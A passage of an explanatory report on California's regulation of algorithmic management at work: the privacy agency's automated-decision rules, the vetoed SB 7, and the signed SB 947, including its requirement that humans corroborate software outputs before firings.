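The exceptions remove much of the opt-out's value at work. An employer can refuse an opt-out from hiring software that it uses solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, provided that the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software used solely to assign work or set pay. Under the 2024 proposal, both exceptions also required the employer to evaluate the technology, or review the vendor's evaluation, and adopt safeguards for accuracy and nondiscrimination. After May 2025, the technology still had to work and not discriminate, but the employer no longer had to evaluate it to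 rely on the exception. The coalition found it hard to imagine an employer that would not use the exception.

The revisions on firing were less one-sided. The proposal had let employers refuse an opt-out where they needed the technology for security, fraud prevention or safety. In January the coalition had warned that companies could misclassify workers' behavior as fraud, for instance if facial recognition software failed to recognize a gig worker. The final rules dropped the security, fraud and safety exception from the opt-out provisions. An employer that uses ADMT to fire people can now refuse an opt-out only if it offers a human appeal.

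The appeal reviewer must understand the technology's output, consider any information the worker submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. In the restaurant example, a reviewer who compared the complaints with the shift schedule would find the error, but the worker would already have lost the job. The coalition said the proposal allowed employers 45 to 90 days to process an appeal, and it asked for a 14-day limit in cases such as firing because many people live paycheck to paycheck.

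It also asked for reviewers who had taken no part in the original decision and whom the employer could not punish for reversing it. Both conditions address a conflict of interest, since the company hears appeals against itself. The final rules include neither condition. They also omit the coalition's most ambitious request, that a person corroborate the output by other means before the employer fires anyone. The January letter acknowledged that full protection would require legislation, and California legislators later took up human review before a firing in SB 7 and SB 947.

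### What the agency cut from risk assessments

A risk assessment under the privacy rules is the nearest equivalent to the impact assessments in Bernhardt's framework. A business must complete the assessment before beginning a risky use of personal data, review it at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The business must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits to those people, itself and the public.

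The 2024 proposal on risk assessments forbade any listed use whose risks outweighed its benefits. The final version replaced this direct ban with the statute's language, under which restricting or prohibiting such uses is the "goal" of an assessment. The coalition had wanted a stronger rule, and in January it had asked for an explicit procedure under which the agency could reject a company's conclusion and order it to stop.

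The California Privacy Protection Agency also removed proposed requirements that would have made assessments easier to check. Businesses don't have to explain how their safeguards address the harms they identify, or record whether they evaluated an ADMT system for accuracy and discrimination. The proposal would have required them to send the agency a summary of each assessment, describing the purpose and the safeguards. They now send the number of assessments, the categories of data involved and an executive's sworn statement that the business carried them out. The agency can still demand the full reports, which a business must supply within 30 days.

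Employees whose jobs involve processing the data must contribute to the risk assessment, and they would normally work in human resources or information technology. A business may also consult the people whose data it uses, or organizations that represent them, but is not required to. The coalition had asked for consultation with workers and their unions, and for employers to share the results. It also wanted the list of possible harms to mention injuries from productivity systems, stress from automated quotas and interference with the right to unionize. The final list includes physical, economic and psychological harms as examples a business may consider, but omits those workplace cases.

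The risk assessment requirement in these rules partly answers the objection about self-exemption. An employer must do a risk assessment if it uses automated processing to infer a worker's performance, reliability or behavior from systematic observation, such as location tracking or video. This applies even if a manager makes every decision, so a warehouse that escapes the ADMT rules could still have to assess its tracking system. The agency could read that assessment, but the rules do not require the employer to show it to the workers.

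According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, the state's Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on September 22, 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties start later:

- **January 1, 2027:** Businesses that use ADMT for significant decisions must comply with the notice, opt-out and access rules.
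- **December 31, 2027:** Businesses must have assessed risky uses that began before 2026 and are still continuing.
- **April 1, 2028:** Businesses must send the agency their first information about risk assessments.

No evidence yet exists, therefore, on whether workers will use the new rights or employers will redesign their procedures to avoid them.

### Employers' objections to cost, scope and authority

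Business groups thought the rules still went too far after the agency narrowed them. Some told the agency that the definition of ADMT still covered ordinary tools that companies had used for decades, including software for analyzing performance or determining eligibility for routine bonuses. They warned that compliance would be a burden, particularly for businesses with few staff. One proposal would have limited the rules to machine-learning systems that make final decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would have excluded the simple payroll thresholds that Negrón describes.

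On cost, the coalition replied that employers already have the information needed for a pre-use notice and could automate the notices, issuing them when people apply for a job or start work. It also pointed out that the proposal exempted routine administrative data processing from risk assessments. The reply is persuasive for standard notices but weaker for individual requests, because someone at the company may have to reconstruct how a system treated one person. The rules reduce that burden by allowing a summary response when a business has used ADMT on the same person more than four times in a year.

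Critics and the coalition disagreed about what voters and legislators had authorized the agency to do. CalChamber (2025) objected in February that the proposal conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. After the May revision, another critic argued that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems, so even "substantially replace" exceeded its powers. The coalition thought the new definition was too narrow, because the CCPA tells the agency to cover profiling, which includes predicting a person's performance at work.

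The California Privacy Protection Agency rejected both readings. It told businesses that its mandate was not limited to "solely" automated decisions, which implies that the law did not force it to adopt the narrower definition. It told worker advocates that it could focus on decisions without human involvement because these carried a higher risk. It said the change would give businesses clarity and simplify implementation "at this time", which leaves room for a broader definition later. The coalition attributed the retreat to what it understood to be an intense campaign to influence the rules.

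### Whether information is enough

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, signed both coalition letters as an individual but has a more basic criticism of this kind of law. She argues that transparency and consent do little for workers in a subordinate position. In the restaurant example, the chain could explain the worker's score perfectly and still set the threshold at 60, or raise it to 70 next month. To opt out, she would have to tell the company that controls her shifts that she objects to its software. The ban on retaliation would help only if she could show why her hours later fell.

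Bernhardt's position is compatible with much of this criticism. She holds that workers need information before they can exercise other rights, including the right to bargain over technology. Bargaining addresses Dubal's point more directly than disclosure does because it gives workers a say in what the system measures and where the threshold is set.

The January letter described hotel software that told housekeepers which room to clean next but ignored the location of their carts. Housekeepers could end up pushing heavy loads over longer distances and risk penalties for missing their quotas. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University then worked with hotel workers and their union on a redesign intended to give housekeepers more discretion and reduce their workload. The workers could contribute to the design because they knew about a defect that the software's designers had missed, but the letter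 reported no measured effect on workloads.

Equitable Growth argued in 2026 that union contracts are already protecting US workers from automated management and surveillance. The large majority of private-sector workers have no union, so they cannot rely on such contracts. The California survey by Mac and colleagues also suggests that union membership alone does not keep monitoring out of a workplace. The survey did not compare contracts with and without rules on technology, so it cannot show whether such rules work.

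## 2025 to 2026: human review of firing and discipline in California law

The coalition that wrote to California's privacy agency in January 2025 acknowledged that full protection for workers would require legislation. State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill, SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, in December 2024. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the Teamsters sponsored it, meaning they formally backed it and campaigned for it. They also sponsored its successor, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. Legislative staff cited Bernhardt's research in their analyses of both bills, but they did not list the Labor Center as a sponsor or supporter or credit her with drafting either bill.

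### How SB 7 shrank and still failed

In July 2025, SB 7 still contained much of what Bernhardt's framework called for. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7* (2025), a staff analysis, describes that version. Employers would have had to notify workers 30 days before introducing an automated decision system that affected them, and tell job applicants if hiring involved one. The bill would have barred employers from using software to predict workers' behavior, beliefs or emotions. It would have let them use personal data to set pay only if the data related directly to the job or differences in pay reflected the cost of doing the work.

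A worker who lost a job through such a system could have appealed within 30 days. Someone who had taken no part in the decision would have had 14 business days to answer. If the worker won, the employer would have had 21 business days to reinstate them.

A business coalition led by CalChamber said the appeal undermined at-will employment, the rule that lets an employer fire a worker without giving a reason. It said a small restaurant with one manager would have to pay an outsider to hear appeals. It also cited an estimate by Encina Advisors that appeals and data requests would cost California businesses more than $1 billion a year, even if only a fraction of employees made them. The unions replied that reviewers tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so workers needed a second chance. The restaurant objection is fair, but an exemption for very small employers would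 have met it.

Legislators instead removed the appeal for everyone. They also removed the limits on pay and on predicting behavior, along with workers' right to sue. The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), kept advance notice, notice to applicants and a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for employment decisions. It required a human reviewer for some firings but did not specify what should happen if the reviewer disagreed with the software.

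Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis of the later bill by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, quotes his main reasons. He considered the restrictions too broad and defended customer ratings as a way to reward good employees. He also wanted to see how the privacy agency's new rules worked before adding a law. According to the National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used even innocuous tools. CalChamber (2025) thanked him for listening to the bill's opponents.

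The complaint about notices had some basis, because SB 7 covered software that only assigned shifts or tasks. The case for waiting was weaker, because employers would not have to follow the agency's rules on automated decisions until January 2027. Those rules also exempt a system if a qualified manager properly reviews its output.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026. It did not require advance notice or cover hiring, but it restored several provisions that SB 7 had lost. It required an investigation whenever software "assisted" with a firing, whereas the vetoed SB 7 had required a review only when an employer relied primarily on the software. CalChamber's coalition objected that employers would have to investigate regardless of whether the software contributed 1 percent of a decision or 99 percent.

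At an April hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement* (2026), Ashley Hoffman of CalChamber gave the example of a forklift driver whom software repeatedly reports for unsafe driving. A manager watches the driver and sees nothing wrong, but the reports resume once the manager leaves. As Hoffman read the bill, the company could not discipline the driver because nobody could corroborate the reports. She said the Chamber accepted the idea of a human in the loop but disagreed about when and how to require one.

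Other opponents wanted exemptions. Uber and Lyft argued that the bill conflicted with Proposition 22, a ballot measure that governs appeals by app-based drivers, and with a 2025 law that lets drivers bargain over losing access to an app. Groups representing cities and counties said nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing the technology.

Successive amendments removed workers' right to sue, limits on pay and customer ratings, and the general ban on predicting behavior. The last changes came on August 21 (LegiScan, *CA SB947*, 2026). They replaced "worker" with "employee", which excluded independent contractors, and employers would have to provide a description of a worker's data instead of a copy (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026).

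| | SB 7, July 2025 | SB 7 as vetoed | SB 947, March 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before use | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notice to job applicants | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Limits on using personal data to set pay | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Limits on customer ratings | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Appeal after a firing | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent contractors covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
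| Workers can sue | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Dropping contractors from SB 947 weakened the law for some of the workers the unions had used as main examples when they supported the bill. These included Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors who can lose their work through an app. The law will protect these drivers only if they can show that they are legally employees.

The Assembly passed the final version by 53 votes to 14. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that unions had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. The bill also lacked two features he had criticized in 2025. It had never required advance notice, and the amendments had removed the rule on customer ratings.

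### What the signed law requires

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), takes effect on July 1, 2027. It covers private and public employers and bans three uses of automated decision systems outright:

- Employers cannot use them to break labor, safety or civil rights laws.
- Employers cannot use them to infer an employee's protected characteristics, such as race or disability.
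- Employers cannot use them to "predict and take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights.

Earlier versions of the third ban said "predict, or take adverse action". Because of the change to "and", a company could argue that it has not broken this rule if it predicts which of its stores are likely to unionize but punishes nobody.

An employer also cannot rely solely on a system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies "primarily" on the output, a person must corroborate the decision. That person may use performance evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews, interviews or the data behind the output. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer cannot use it for that decision. In this respect SB 947 is stronger than the bill Newsom vetoed.

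Letting reviewers use the system's own data answers Hoffman's objection, because a manager could check the forklift's speed records. It can also expose some errors. Shane Gusman of the Teamsters told the April hearing about in-vehicle technology that flags drivers as drowsy when they turn to watch someone who might step into the road. If the system records video, anyone who watches it should see the mistake. Reviewing the system's data works badly when the data is wrong or leaves out the explanation for what happened.

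Under SB 947, an employer that relied primarily on an automated system must give the employee a separate written notice when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied on the system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name someone the employee can contact and explain that the law forbids retaliation. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their data. These requirements partly restore a protection lost in 2025, when the privacy agency dropped a post-use notice from its rules.

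The Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces wage law, can investigate, issue citations and order temporary relief. Public prosecutors can also sue. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, compared with the $10,000 that AB 1651 proposed for firing someone based solely on a system's output. In court, the commissioner or a prosecutor can also seek punitive damages. A union contract can waive the law if it does so explicitly and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. Some federally required aircraft and defense work is exempt.

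### How the law would apply to one firing

Suppose an insurance company scores its claims processors on how many files they finish and how long their keyboards are idle. The software recommends dismissing anyone whose score stays below 50 for a month. One processor scores 44 because the claims database was down for two days and the software counted those hours as idle.

1. The law applies because she is an employee and the software analyzes data to produce a score that assists a decision. SB 947 does not require the company to have told her about the score in advance.
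2. The company cannot fire her solely because of the 44. If the score is its main reason, a person must corroborate the decision.
3. The reviewer checks the activity log and sees two idle days. Since the system used this log, the company can say that it has corroborated the score. A reviewer who also asked her supervisor would learn about the outage and should reject the score as misleading.
4. If the company fires her anyway, she receives the notice and can request a description of her data, which may reveal the two idle days.
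5. She can explain the outage to the company's contact, but the company does not have to reconsider. She can also complain to the Labor Commissioner, who could examine whether the company really corroborated the score.

Under the July 2025 version of SB 7, she could have appealed to someone new and regained her job. The privacy rules, which SB 947 leaves in force, might still let her appeal, because a quick look at the log may not be enough human involvement to exempt the company.

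SB 947 may not cover the case that Senate staff used to illustrate the need for it. A company's computers locked out a man named Diallo because a departing manager had not renewed his three-year contract in a new system. His own manager could not stop the process, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay before the company found the cause. SB 947 excludes "identity and access management tools" from its definition of an automated decision system, and Diallo may not have been an employee.

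### Whether employers can exempt themselves

The law does not define "primarily", and employers must decide for themselves whether their use of software meets that threshold. Suppose the insurer's software flags six of its 400 processors, and a manager reads those six files and fires four people. The company can say the manager's judgment decided each case. But the manager never opened the other 394 files, so the software alone determined who was at risk of being fired.

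New York's hiring law and the privacy rules leave employers similar room, but SB 947 limits it more. Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the output or that it followed the law. An employer that attributes the decision to a manager's judgment will therefore need evidence of what the manager considered, which gives it a reason to conduct and document a real review.

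This rule helps only once somebody discovers that software was involved. An employer that thinks it did not rely primarily on a system sends no notice, and the employee may never suspect anything. The rule also appears to contain a drafting error, because it applies once a system "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the law's other requirements refer to discipline and termination. An employer could argue that the burden of proof does not shift for firings, but the end of the same sentence mentions termination, which suggests otherwise.

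The "assists" standard would have made evasion harder but produced many notices about software that barely affected decisions. Advance notice would have been a less burdensome remedy. An employee who already knew about the productivity score would know what to ask the Labor Commissioner to investigate.

The meaning of "primarily" probably matters more than the ban on relying solely on software. The unions cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and firings, and 20 percent of those managers let it decide without human input. If those figures are accurate, only 12 percent of all managers let AI decide alone, while another 48 percent use it with some unknown degree of human involvement.

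### Whether human review catches mistakes

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, challenged this kind of safeguard in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed systems appear legitimate. He wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works before adopting it. Green was writing about governments, but SB 947 is open to the same criticism because an employer can use an untested score as long as someone corroborates it.

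In a more recent experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. The main candidates were equally qualified men of different races. Participants who had no AI advice, or racially neutral advice, selected the groups at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90 percent of the time.

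The participants could read the résumés themselves, but biased advice still influenced them. Because the candidates were equally qualified, the résumés gave them little reason to reject the advice. A manager reviewing a firing might find more decisive evidence, such as a record of the database outage, but might also have more to lose by contradicting the company's software.

Supporters of human review reply that it can work if reviewers have independent evidence, enough time and real authority. AB 1651 would have required all of these. In the insurance example, a reviewer who had to look beyond the activity log would have been more likely to discover the outage. Wilson and colleagues did not test reviewers who had these advantages, so their results do not refute this argument. But SB 947 makes independent evidence optional and sets no standard for the reviewer's time, training or authority.

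*Regulating Algorithmic Management* (2023), by Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl and colleagues, proposes banning fully automated dismissals. It also proposes a right to meaningful review afterward, consultation before an employer introduces a system, and impact assessments. SB 947 includes the ban but none of the other three measures.

In her 2024 testimony, Bernhardt also called for workers to be able to override the systems they use in their own jobs. Under SB 947, a manager checks software's output about an employee, whereas a right to override would let a nurse reject software's advice about a patient, using knowledge the manager may lack. AB 1979, which Newsom also signed, is a step toward such a right because it keeps licensed professionals in charge of clinical decisions. He vetoed a separate bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

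The European Union's Platform Work Directive gives some workers stronger rights than SB 947 does. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Workers can demand a review and must receive a reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the systems must have the training and authority to override them, and platforms cannot punish them for doing so. The directive protects self-employed workers, whom SB 947 leaves out, but it does not cover ordinary workplaces such as the insurance office. EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write it into national law.

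### The rest of the package and Bernhardt's verdict

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1883, the same day. The law bans employers from using AI-powered surveillance to recognize, infer or predict workers' emotions or to collect their neural data, according to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which co-sponsored it. In 2023, Bernhardt and her co-authors had called for a ban on predicting workers' emotions. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that her hoarse voice made her struggle with software that scores her empathy. A human reviewer could correct an individual score, but a ban also prevents the monitoring.

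Other new laws prohibit AI surveillance in workplace bathrooms and require employers to give workers more information about layoffs caused by AI. Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. The veto leaves the law short of what Bernhardt wants, because unions can influence a system more easily before an employer has paid for it.

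The Labor Center's 2025 review covered more than 350 state bills and laws on technology at work, but few states had limited how employers could use it. In *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the country. The president of the Massachusetts Labor Federation responded to the signing by urging her own state to act.

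Bernhardt called the California package "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" in an interview with Merchant (2026), *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. She credited the state's unions and said much more remained to be done to give workers a robust set of technology rights. She also said there were "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That overstates the gap, since California workers already had rights over their data and New York City required bias audits of some hiring tools. But neither law required an employer to corroborate a score before using it to fire someone.
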